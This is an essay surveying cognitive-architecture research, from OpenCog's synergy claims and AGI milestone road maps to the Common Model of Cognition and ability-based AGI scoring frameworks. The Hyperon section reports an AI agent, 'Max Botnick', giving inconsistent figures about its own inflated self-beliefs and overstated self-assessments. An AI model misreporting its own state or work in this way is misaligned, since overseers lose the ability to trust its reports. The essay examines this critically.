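A known correspondence between running a program and deriving a proof makes the translation possible. Translating is worthwhile if the whole process takes fewer steps than using PLN alone. If PLN alone would need 10,000 steps, while each of the two translations takes 100 and the evolutionary search takes 2,000, translating saves 7,800 steps.

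A 2017 paper by Goertzel formalizes this as a measure. Two processes have synergy to the extent that, across many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. By this measure alone, a chess program and a route planner would score well, although neither can help the other. The paper therefore conjectures that synergy also requires translation between the two to take little computation. The processes must be similar enough to use each other's partial results, yet different enough to get stuck in different situations. For three processes, synergy means that the system gets stuck much more often with any two of them than with all three, so measuring it would amount to an ablation. The paper reports no such measurements. Goertzel calls its account of synergy in his own system somewhat "hand-wavy" and notes that nobody had yet systematically studied the synergy between clustering and blending.

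### Pets, robots and two small experiments

OpenCog's early demonstrations were mostly animated characters. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues describe PetBrain, an OpenCog system for a character in an online virtual world. It could hold simple conversations in English about what it perceived and did, use what it saw to work out what a pronoun referred to, and answer simple questions about its surroundings. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) describes the same architecture controlling virtual agents and robots, and discusses how learning procedures and learning facts assist each other there. These systems show that the parts could run together, but a comparison is needed to determine whether they did better together.

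Goertzel also worked with David Hanson on Sophia, a humanoid robot that became a celebrity. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he recalls taking great pains to explain that Sophia was less aware than it looked, and that many people ignored him. His CV (Goertzel, 2021) lists a period as chief technology officer of Genescient, a company that applied machine learning to the genes of long-lived fruit flies. The analysis was useful but specialised, and it does not show whether the whole architecture had any general competence.

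Two published experiments tested for synergy between PLN and ECAN. *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Belayneh, Iklé and colleagues, 2014) tested them together on two standard problems in probabilistic reasoning. PLN handled these adequately, and ECAN offered "little added value". *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues, 2016) reported synergy on an inference problem it described as very simple.

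The disappointing result counts less against OpenCog than it seems to, because attention allocation is meant to keep a search from growing unmanageably large, and a small, tidy problem gives it little to do. But the successful experiment also used a simple problem, and neither experiment shows whether the effect grows with the size of the problem, as the theory requires. OpenCog's main idea is that its parts help each other, and this is thin evidence for it, not much more than Soar had from Gorski and Laird's experiment with episodic memory and reinforcement learning.

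### The 2011 argument

Goertzel and Wigmore set out to explain why nobody could agree on a test of partial progress. Their argument has five steps.

1. Tests of the finished product are easy to name, such as fooling judges in a text conversation or earning a university degree as a robot student. But nobody knows how to tell that a system is 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there.
2. Researchers have proposed intermediate tests, such as entering an unfamiliar American house and making coffee, answering questions about a story, passing the elementary-school reading curriculum, or learning an arbitrary video game. For each one, some researchers think that only a nearly general system could pass, while others think that a specialised program would do.
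3. Suppose human-level intelligence needs ten components that depend on each other. A system with all ten is human-level, one with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.
4. Suppose also that for any given task there is a system much simpler than any six of the ten components that does the task better than those six could. Goertzel and Wigmore call the combination "tricky cognitive synergy". They find it plausible because a component that must cooperate with many others needs extra flexibility. Fitting a process tightly into OpenCog did tend to take them more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.
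5. A narrow system will then pass any intermediate test more easily than a partly finished general one. Developers should therefore not worry much about producing impressive results along the way, since, as they put it, "2/3 of a human brain may not be much use".

They said they had proved nothing and would celebrate if somebody found a good measure. They also admitted that the ten components were a simplification, since no theorist had a definite list of ten. Their numbers resemble the product column in the first section's table, where eight perfect parts out of ten gave 0.09.

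The argument conflates the claim that a specialist will beat a partial general system at any given task with the claim that the partial system can hardly do anything. The first can be true without the second. A calculator beats every person at sums, but people are still good at sums and at many other things. A system with six components might likewise lose to a specialist at every task and still be moderately good at fifty of them. Goertzel and Wigmore's experience of integrating software supports only the first claim, because it shows that specialists are easier to build.

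Goertzel weakened the idea when he restated it in 2017. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, he and Monroe write only that a highly synergetic set of ten processes may have no highly synergetic subset of five. Five of the processes could still be quite useful together.

### What could count against it

An argument that excuses poor results must be testable in some other way, and commenters under the original post discussed possible tests. Russell Wallace suggested a compound test of many different tasks. Goertzel objected that the ranking of systems would depend on how much weight each task got. He told another commenter that a general system would not beat a bundle of specialised programs on an average over narrow tasks until it was rather advanced. He thought measuring how fast systems learn would not help either, because a developer could program the final ability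 in advance and reveal it gradually. He did think a test might work if it used a wide variety of tasks that no competitor had seen beforehand. He predicted that most general systems would do very badly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, then improve steadily.

This prediction would be wrong if an incomplete system scored moderately on unseen tasks and improved a little with each added component. Tests of roughly this kind now exist. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around it, and 99.9 percent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Testing Goertzel's claim would require scores for a series of OpenCog versions,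 each with one more component than the last, and no such series exists.

A commenter named Josh Jordan proposed a different measure, the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of a large sample of text. Goertzel answered that small advances would come from tinkering, that dramatic ones would be extremely hard, and that "intermediate progress may not be feasible". His answer has held up poorly, because compressing text well amounts to predicting it well, and language models have become useful for more kinds of task as their predictions gradually improved. Goertzel could still reply that language models took another route, since he and Wigmore allowed that there may be many routes to general intelligence and their claim concerned systems assembled from interacting parts.

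Suppose a sceptic gives a design a 20 percent chance of being right. If the tricky synergy hypothesis is true, a correct design will look weak halfway through perhaps 95 percent of the time and a wrong one 99 percent of the time. Weak results then lower her estimate only to about 19 percent, as Goertzel and Wigmore would say. If the hypothesis is false, and a correct design would look weak only 30 percent of the time, the same results lower her estimate to 7 percent. How much weak results should count therefore depends almost entirely on the hypothesis. Even if it is true, it gives no basis for the initial 20 percent, so a project that expects no encouraging results has to rely on the quality of its theory.

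Goertzel and Wigmore call a property of a system tricky if it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. If general intelligence is tricky in this sense, that could explain why partial systems perform poorly. It would also make a complete system less likely to succeed, because a design with all ten components may still fail if a few details are wrong.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had made a similar argument before, took this further in the comments. He said developers hope that a small change to a system's mechanism will produce a small improvement in its behaviour, so that they can improve it step by step. Loosemore expected that in some cases even a slightly better system would need a very different mechanism. A team in that position would adjust its program for years without making progress or knowing why. He thought this problem arises within modules as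 well as between them, and Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules had it.

Goertzel and Loosemore disagreed about the remedy. Goertzel thought that careful analysis could find a workable design, which the team would then tune by experiment. Loosemore thought that evolution had already found a relatively smooth region of possible designs around the human brain, so builders should stay as close to human psychology as they can. He also wanted anyone who claimed success on a test such as the coffee test to show how the same system had learned its earlier skills. Goertzel liked the idea but pointed out that a determined developer could fake the history.

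### Does brain injury support it?

Tom Michael, who assesses patients' mental abilities for a living, told Goertzel that he recognized synergy from his work with people with brain injuries. Some rare symptoms, such as confabulation (sincerely reporting things that never happened), may come from damage to one small area. But a common problem such as poor working memory can follow damage to any of several areas, because working memory needs them all to work together. Planning depends on so many processes that a test can show it is impaired without showing which process has failed.

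This fits step 3 for planning. But Michael also said that researchers can split abilities like self-control and decision-making into parts by studying patients with focal injuries, who lose some parts and keep others. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting new memories of events after surgeons removed part of both his temporal lobes in 1953. He could still hold a conversation, and his IQ remained above average.

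Molaison had grown up with a whole brain, so his case might show only that a fully developed mind can survive losing a part. A 1997 study by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues provides a closer parallel to a machine that never had the part. They described three young people who had suffered damage at birth or in childhood to the hippocampus, a structure essential for remembering events. All three had very poor memory for daily life, but they attended ordinary schools, and their language, reading and factual knowledge were low-average to average.

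Whether patients like Molaison count as dramatically impaired depends on the measure. He needed care for the rest of his life, yet he did as well as healthy people on many individual tests. Severe damage to the brainstem areas that keep a person awake, however, takes away everything else too. The evidence from patients therefore suggests that a few parts are indispensable, while damage to most others removes only some abilities. It doesn't support the claim that a mind with eight parts out of ten is nearly useless.

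### Why the team started again

By about 2020 OpenCog's developers complained mainly that the system did not scale and was hard to use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a standard neural network library, so that logic and learned networks could work together. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog was considerably slower than the networks, especially when they ran on graphics chips. Several developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch, under the name Hyperon.

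The team considered storing the AtomSpace in an existing database but found none that supported the matching they wanted, in which both the query and the stored entries can contain blanks. They also designed MeTTa so that reasoning rules would be entries in the AtomSpace that the system could inspect and change. Goertzel had long thought that AI researchers should resist inventing languages, because some who did so realized thirty years later that they had spent their careers on the language. He argued that this case was different because the team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

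OpenCog's record is hard to interpret. Its builders have changed the system's foundations more than once since the 1990s, so nobody has measured one system's abilities over a long period as it gained components.

Money was a constraint throughout. Goertzel's CV lists subcontracts from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, through Dartmouth College and Lockheed Martin, and a partnership on game AI with Hong Kong Polytechnic University. These sponsors paid for particular projects, but under Goertzel's theory they would have had to be patient until the whole system was in place. In 2017 SingularityNET, his company for running AI services on a decentralised network, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. Hyperon's developers now do much of their work there.

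### Hyperon in 2026

OmegaClaw is the first Hyperon product that ordinary people can talk to. The agent began as a few hundred lines of code by Patrick Hammer, who also developed ONA, the practical version of NARS. A language model handles the conversation, and the AtomSpace supplies long-term memory and some logical reasoning. In 2023 Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that human-level intelligence would "defy achievement" by anything centred on language models. OmegaClaw depends on them, though the team plans to move control step by step into the AtomSpace. Goertzel says the agent is not yet human-level. He describes the Hyperon layer as thin and says it still lacks, among other things, good control of inference and the ability to create new concepts.

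Goertzel's main example is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. He had used language models to write a mathematical paper on when honesty benefits an intelligent system. Max objected that the paper assumed a system could detect its own inconsistencies. As evidence, it cited an earlier review in which five of its seven beliefs about itself were found to be inflated, and only a human colleague had noticed. Goertzel accepted the objection and changed the theorem.

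The objection was a good one, but the exchange is weaker evidence than Goertzel suggests. He was impressed that Max tied the theory to measurements of its own behaviour, yet Max later gave the number of inflated beliefs that the colleague had caught as two out of seven. According to the post's subtitle, the agent "reprogrammed itself", whereas Max reported that the new checks were built but not yet running in its main loop. Most of Max's performance may also have come from the language model. Goertzel says that even a modest amount of Hyperon gives the agent more of "a there there" than an ordinary chatbot has. To test this, somebody would have to run the same language model with and without the AtomSpace on the same tasks.

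At a 2026 conference on general intelligence, many people told Goertzel that they were asking AI agents to download dozens of papers, including his, and combine them into one general system. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel (2026) argues that this is hopeless because any component that works in a small test needs a lot of adjustment before it works at scale, and nobody can adjust dozens at once. He proposes starting with a working agent, adding one mechanism, comparing the new version with the old under matched conditions, and keeping the mechanism only if it helps.

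He anticipates an objection from his own earlier work, that performance might leap only when all 20 key mechanisms are present. He still expects such leaps, but now thinks a good new component will usually improve many measures immediately, even if it harms a few and has not yet reached its full effect. For instance, a system that gains the ability to deliberate will do better on hard problems and perhaps worse where a quick reaction is enough.

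This is a considerable retreat from 2011. If good components usually help at once, a component that helps with nothing is probably a bad one, and weak intermediate results are evidence after all. The proposal includes the experiments that OpenCog never had. With three mechanisms, the team would test all eight combinations. If one mechanism adds 2 points, another adds 3, and the two together add 9, 4 of those points come from synergy. Narrow systems, which in 2011 made every test useless, would now be used to calibrate the tests. The designers would change any test that a simple trick can pass or that no specialized system can.

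While planning this, Goertzel and his colleagues noticed that they did not yet have the set of tests. They have since sketched ten environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory. Goertzel lists several ways the plan could fail, one being that the mechanisms may not help each other.

### Goertzel's dates

Goertzel's best-known forecast is the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". By a singularity he meant the runaway progress he expects once machines exceed human intelligence. The ten years ended in 2016 without a human-level machine. He reused nearly the same title for a book of essays in 2014, and if the ten years are counted from then, they ended in 2024. The condition in brackets makes the forecast hard to refute, since one can always say that nobody tried hard enough, but it also made the forecast of little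 use to anyone planning for what would actually happen.

In early 2024 he said it was quite plausible that human-level AI would arrive within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. In his 2026 proposal he forecast "a striking explosion in traction and capability" for his own projects over the next three, six or twelve months. Those twelve months have not yet passed.

The window that opens in 2027 may be harder to judge than the earlier deadlines. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, and the AGI Society points out that no test is generally accepted. If Goertzel's date turns out to be right, the machine may well be developed from the language models that he expected to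 fall short.

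## Surveys, milestones and explanations of the stall, 2009–2019

Goertzel and Wigmore thought that nobody could tell a quarter-finished general system from one that was three quarters finished. In the same period, other researchers tried to assess the field as a whole by surveying what existing architectures could do, drawing up milestones on the way to human-level AI, and looking for a design that rival architectures shared.

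### Counting 84 architectures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found 195 architectures in surveys, online catalogues and Google Scholar. They kept only implemented architectures with at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications, and left out philosophical designs and low-level simulations of the brain. Of the 84 that remained, 49 were still active in 2016, meaning that their developers had published a paper or updated a website or code within the past year. The list includes Soar, ACT-R, NARS and Goertzel's design for OpenCog, but not Cyc. The average project was about 15 years old.

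Most of the effort had gone into choosing actions, memory, learning and reasoning. Almost half of the architectures had no vision, and only seven could do anything creative, such as improvising a story or composing music. Very few could work out what another person knows or believes. When a person told a robot running Polyscheme, one of the few that could, to go to a traffic cone in a room that held two, the robot worked out that the person could see only one and went to that one. Kotseruba and Tsotsos concluded that no system came close to having even the abilities they had reviewed, a small part of the nearly 3,000 listed in one survey of human abilities.

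They also collected more than 900 projects that used these architectures. More than a third replicated psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. The rest included games, language, computer vision, virtual characters and models of people at work, such as helicopter crews. Different architectures tended to serve different purposes. Nearly all the work on classifying data, for example, came from a few systems that researchers used as neural networks.

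The architectures had been used in nine hundred projects, but most could not carry abilities or knowledge from one task to the next. Researchers usually built a separate model for each task, with its own settings or knowledge base, as they did with ACT-R. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found few exceptions, and their example is the architecture behind Spaun, which performs eight tasks.

The counts for the 84 architectures cannot show whether those with more abilities also did more kinds of task. They record that an architecture has some form of memory or vision, but not how good it is, or whether it belongs to the architecture or to a program written for one demonstration. The number of projects also depends on how many researchers used an architecture, and ACT-R and Soar had large communities. Kotseruba and Tsotsos discourage using their data to compare architectures.

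### A road map without a fixed route

In October 2009 a group of researchers, including Goertzel, met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to plan a route to human-level AI. The resulting road map, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), took its goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who wanted a system that could learn to do most of the jobs people do for pay.

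Adams and colleagues proposed a series of milestone scenarios, arranged by the stages of a child's development. In one, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls. In others, a robot attends preschool, a program works through the school reading curriculum, or a virtual student joins a real high-school class. The series also includes the coffee test, in which a robot must knock at a stranger's door, explain itself, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

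They also listed 14 areas of competence, such as perception, planning and social interaction, and suggested tasks for testing them. One preschool task tests whether a system understands that people can have false beliefs. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is.

This gave them a rough scale. A system that did well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25 percent of the 14 areas (about four) would have made interesting progress. At 50 percent (seven) the progress would be very substantial, and at 90 percent (about thirteen) the system would be almost there. The scale is useful only if competence grows gradually. On the view that Goertzel, who co-authored the scale, had published with Wigmore a year earlier, a system would score close to zero until shortly before it reached the goal.

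Adams and colleagues acknowledged that the scale was imprecise and gave several reasons why partial progress was hard to measure. Human intelligence is too varied for one fine-grained test, and cognitive science had no complete list of its components. Researchers also disagreed about the order in which a system should acquire abilities. Those working on robots or neural networks usually started with perception and movement, while those working on logic started with language and inference. The road map sets no fixed order because any order would have favoured one group.

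Another weakness of a long list of tasks is that a developer can write a separate program for each one and add a switch that picks the right program. Adams and colleagues therefore recommended tasks that require learning, in settings the developers could not know in advance, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. They also repeated a warning from Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may be impossible to extend to the others. A score of 50 percent therefore would not show that a system could be extended to the remaining tasks.

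The video-game scenario was the first to see rapid progress, although Adams and colleagues had thought that even Pong might be too hard as a starting point. DeepMind's Atari program came from outside the cognitive architecture projects. It learned many games, but it trained a new network for each one, so no single network could play them all.

### What three architectures agreed on

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom tried to agree on the parts of a mind, whereas the road map had listed abilities. Laird worked on Soar, Lebiere on ACT-R, and Rosenbloom, who had helped create Soar, was developing an architecture called Sigma. They named their proposal the standard model of the mind, after the standard model of particle physics, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition.

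The Common Model of Cognition has five components: perception, action, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and a procedural memory for skills. Working memory connects the others, and perception also has a direct link to action. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) counts sixteen further assumptions about how the components work. One is that much of the processing happens in parallel but behaviour is sequential, with a decision about every 50 milliseconds in people. Another is that complex behaviour such as planning comes from a series of these decisions, so a mind needs no planning module.

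Nobody can run the Common Model as a program. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) describes it as abstract and "radically incomplete". It includes only what the community agrees a humanlike mind must have, and there was still no consensus about emotion or about metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. According to the organisers of a symposium on the model, on USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* page, missing topics may still be important, but researchers need to reach agreement on them. The model is therefore a list of necessary parts that may not be sufficient, and a machine with all five components could still lack most of what a general intelligence needs.

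### Does the agreement show that they are right?

Agreement among the three systems is weaker evidence because their designers did not work independently. Soar and ACT-R both grew out of the production systems that Newell and others developed in the 1970s, Rosenbloom worked on two of the three architectures, and the designers borrowed from each other. Soar, for example, adopted a form of ACT-R's activation.

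Soar's change to its long-term memory is stronger evidence than the rest of the convergence. Its designers gave up their early principle that production rules suit all long-term knowledge and added a separate memory for facts, which Anderson's systems already had. They probably did so because the principle had caused real difficulty, although this shows only that the separate memory was useful to programs of this kind.

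Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, doubted that the three systems agreed at all. They objected that similar boxes and arrows in a diagram do not prove a similar design. As a test, they proposed that the builders write the rule that any number multiplied by 1 equals itself, using each architecture's own notation for facts, and then prove that the three versions are equivalent. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom had offered no such proof. The test sets a very demanding standard for an engineering design. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes later work that partly answers the objection by writing the model's structure as a formal specification against which researchers can check an architecture.

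Their discussion of consciousness, which they think the model wrongly leaves out, raises a more damaging point. ACT-R holds one chunk in each buffer, while Soar's working memory has no size limit and its rules can match anything in it. Both systems have a component called "working memory", but it works quite differently in each.

*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) questions the comparison with the Standard Model of physics. That model makes predictions because it rests on laws of symmetry, and nothing similar exists for the mind. Researchers also don't agree on the level of detail at which to list a mind's components. A premature consensus could push promising alternatives aside.

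### Testing the model on brain scans

Andrea Stocco and his colleagues at the University of Washington tested the Common Model on recordings of brain activity. They used a method called dynamic causal modelling, which treats activity in each region as the result of signals from other regions and of outside events:

```
dy/dt = A·y + C·x
```

Here y is the activity of the regions, x is the outside events, A is the strengths of the connections between regions, and C is the effects of the events on each region. A theory of how the brain is connected determines which entries in A can be nonzero. The researchers fit several such theories to the same scans and compare the results.

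In their first studies, the Common Model did better than the alternatives on scans of people doing tasks such as reasoning, arithmetic and understanding language. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, then tested it on 168 people who were lying still without a task. Because there were no outside events, they replaced x with eight slow waves and let every wave affect every region. This made the activity easier to explain without any connections between regions, and so made the test harder for the Common Model. They compared it with six rivals. Three send all signals through a single hub, which is the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe, and the other three send signals through a chain of regions from perception to action. The Common Model again fitted best.

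This is evidence about how the components are connected, taking the five components as given. All six rivals contained the same five, so the test could not show whether they are the right ones or whether something is missing. Sibert and colleagues note that the method cannot be used to discover a design from the data. They also say that the Common Model is broadly a hub design centred on working memory, with one extra link between perception and action, so its advantage over its nearest rival comes from a small difference.

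Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, avoided part of this problem by starting from the data. They looked for cases where past activity in one brain region helps to predict later activity in another, and the resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model. But even a perfect match would show only that human brains have these connections. A machine with the same layout would still need the right contents and learning processes, which the scans do not measure.

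### Were they trying to build a general machine?

One response to the charge that these projects stalled is that many had a different aim. Langley's *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (2017) compares the field to physicists' search for a single theory that explains all known laws. Such a theory can succeed without winning any benchmark. The large share of psychological experiments in the survey supports his view, and Langley and colleagues had noted that most ACT-R publications report how closely the models match human reaction times and errors.

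The defence works well for ACT-R as psychology and for several smaller architectures, but not for Cyc or OpenCog, whose builders forecast practical machines and gave dates for them. Langley also wrote that without research on how the parts of intelligence fit together, AI could outperform people in narrow areas but could not produce agents with human breadth. Given that claim, it is reasonable to ask why architecture research had not produced such agents either.

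### Money, code and tests

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that few architectures were developed outside universities, and that getting even the basic components to work together took years. Funding could also end abruptly, as when DARPA dropped its brain-inspired programme after the design phase. Only a third of the architectures had published code, and papers often left out technical details, so outsiders could not easily reproduce or build on the work.

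Kotseruba and Tsotsos considered inadequate testing by far the most pressing problem, and found calls for better tests in papers from the early 1990s to 2017. Without shared tests, researchers could not tell which designs to abandon. Even in psychology, where they did most of their testing, they rarely tried different architectures on the same experiment. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, was the only task modelled in more than a few architectures, and researchers compared those models with different sets of human data.

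Robots had trouble seeing and handling ordinary objects, so their builders often gave them brightly coloured ones, added barcodes to make objects recognisable, or had the robots grasp soft toys, which are easier to hold.

All of these problems were real. To judge how much each one explains, it helps to look at projects that largely escaped it.

| Suspected cause | Project that largely escaped it | What happened |
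|---|---|---|
| Too little money | Cyc, at about 200 million dollars | It never learned to read on its own |
| Closed code | Soar and ACT-R, which many outside groups used | People still wrote the knowledge for most tasks |
| No shared test | The three Halo Pilot teams | The best scored 49 percent, at about 10,000 dollars a page |
| Weak perception | TacAir-Soar, which received its readings as numbers | It flew missions well and could do nothing else |

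The table does not completely rule out any of these explanations, because a project could escape one problem and suffer from the others. Cyc had money but kept its code closed, and Soar had open code but a much smaller budget. Still, every project in the table faced the difficulty that people had to supply most of its knowledge one subject at a time.

### Hand-written knowledge and the topics Langley missed

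Hand-written knowledge therefore explains the stall better than the other proposed causes do. It accounts for the early gains in R1-Soar and the Halo biology tests, and for why those gains shrank as the work went on and did not spread to other subjects. It is closely related to weak learning. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that researchers still wanted systems that could transfer what they learned to new tasks and add knowledge without disturbing what was already there.

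Langley instead attributed the gaps to what architecture researchers had chosen to study. They had concentrated on action and problem solving and neglected understanding, the formation of new concepts, creativity, emotion and personality. In one of his example stories, John wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Readers see at once that John is threatening to expose her. Soar or ACT-R could store these facts, but a production rule fires only when all its conditions match, and the story leaves most of them unstated. Langley thought that architectures needed a way to make plausible assumptions about what was missing, perhaps by allowing partial matches or reasoning from analogy.

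His diagnosis points to a specific design fault that more rules would not easily repair. He did not think the field had neglected perception or gradual statistical learning. He considered both peripheral, because rats, pigeons and cockroaches have sophisticated senses "but they are not intelligent". He thought better statistical techniques would probably not extend what architectures could do. That judgement has held up badly, because language models acquired their broad knowledge through gradual statistical training.

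### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known opposing explanation. Sutton argued that over seventy years, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation kept getting cheaper. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat those that relied on human understanding. Statistical methods won in speech recognition, and learned networks later replaced hand-designed features in vision. In each case, building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but then progress levelled off. Sutton wrote that search and learning seem to scale without limit, and he wanted researchers to build systems that could discover things rather than build in what people had already discovered.

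The argument fits Cyc closely but fits Soar less neatly, because Newell also wanted a few general mechanisms and Soar both searched and learned. However, Soar could not turn extra computation into new abilities, because it searched and learned only inside problem spaces that people had written. A faster computer would have made R1-Soar quicker, but it would not have extended the program to the parts of the task that nobody had encoded.

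The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that the successful systems were full of human design too. The networks that won in vision, for instance, had a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the image, and people had to choose the networks' structure and collect their training data. Brooks was right that structure matters, so Sutton's examples do not show that a cognitive architecture is useless, but they are better evidence against entering its knowledge by hand. By 2019, none of the classical projects had tested on a large scale whether a fixed set of memories and control processes would help a system that had learned its knowledge from data.

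## Language models and the parts added to them, 2020–2026

Language models became broadly competent with hardly any of the parts that architecture builders thought a mind needs. A language model takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is to follow. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous collection of text. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. The model has no other store of facts, no record of its past, no goal memory and no planner. Its closest equivalent to Soar's working memory is the context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

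In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how wide a range of tasks this design could handle. A user described a task in English, usually with a few examples, and the model attempted it without further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and his colleagues compared eight models of the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose as the models grew. Some individual skills improved more suddenly. The version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit sums right, while the largest got nearly all of them right without an added arithmetic module.

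Newell's group had needed a person to write a problem space for each of Soar's 24 tasks. With language models, a larger version of the same model, trained on more text, improved at translation, reading comprehension and general knowledge all at once. Progress since then has been fairly continuous on broad measures. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Between November 2025 and June 2026, each new record beat the last by at most about three points.

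### Scores for ten abilities

An index built from benchmarks can miss anything that has no benchmark. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) started instead from a theory of human abilities that psychologists have developed over a century of analysing test results. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth ten points each. People check by hand whether a system can do each kind of task. To test long-term memory storage, for instance, a user might ask the system what they discussed with a colleague yesterday.

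| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, yet it passed the chemistry and biology exams that the Halo teams had spent years working on. The rise to 57 came from gains in seven abilities, most of it without a new module in the architects' sense. On-the-spot reasoning went from 0 to 7 because OpenAI trained its models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Soar, by contrast, reasoned by searching problem spaces, with machinery that Newell's group designed for the purpose.

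Hendrycks and his colleagues are more concerned about the gaps. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and warn that strong abilities can hide missing ones. A model with a huge context window can appear to have long-term memory because it can process an entire project at once, but this gets expensive and fails when the work lasts for weeks. Web search can likewise compensate for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and his colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". In the first section's arithmetic, these crude substitutes let a missing part count as 0.3 rather than zero.

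The product rule was about a system's parts, not its abilities. One network produces nearly all of GPT-5's abilities, so a zero for long-term storage need not make it worse at algebra. If the abilities did multiply, GPT-5 would score about 0.2 percent, which is hard to reconcile with how much it could do.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried a compromise. He objects that an average lets knowledge make up for amnesia, and replaces it with a family of means:

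```
score(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)
```

Each s is one ability's score. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count more, and near p = 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4 from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 (his ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one in the table). He notes that 24 is closer than 58 to what GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions got about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support for his method, because a harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different number.

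The stricter score also depends on how zeros are counted. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati counts a zero as one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Counting it as one hundredth would give about 39. Raising long-term storage from 0 to 30 percent adds three points to the ordinary average but lifts the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. The geometric mean will therefore jump when that last gap closes, whether or not the system becomes much more useful.

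Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close the gaps in vision, hearing, speed and false recall. Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures of vision, since leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text. But they think long-term storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the ten-ability definition, gave even odds that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

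### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), on 16 March 2026. It also lists ten abilities, but not the same ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, because speed depends partly on hardware. It has no separate entry for mathematics.

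The proposed test has three stages. Evaluators give a system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Then they report a profile showing the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, which measures breadth better than a single average would. The paper illustrates this with hypothetical systems but does not score any real ones, partly because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition did not exist yet.

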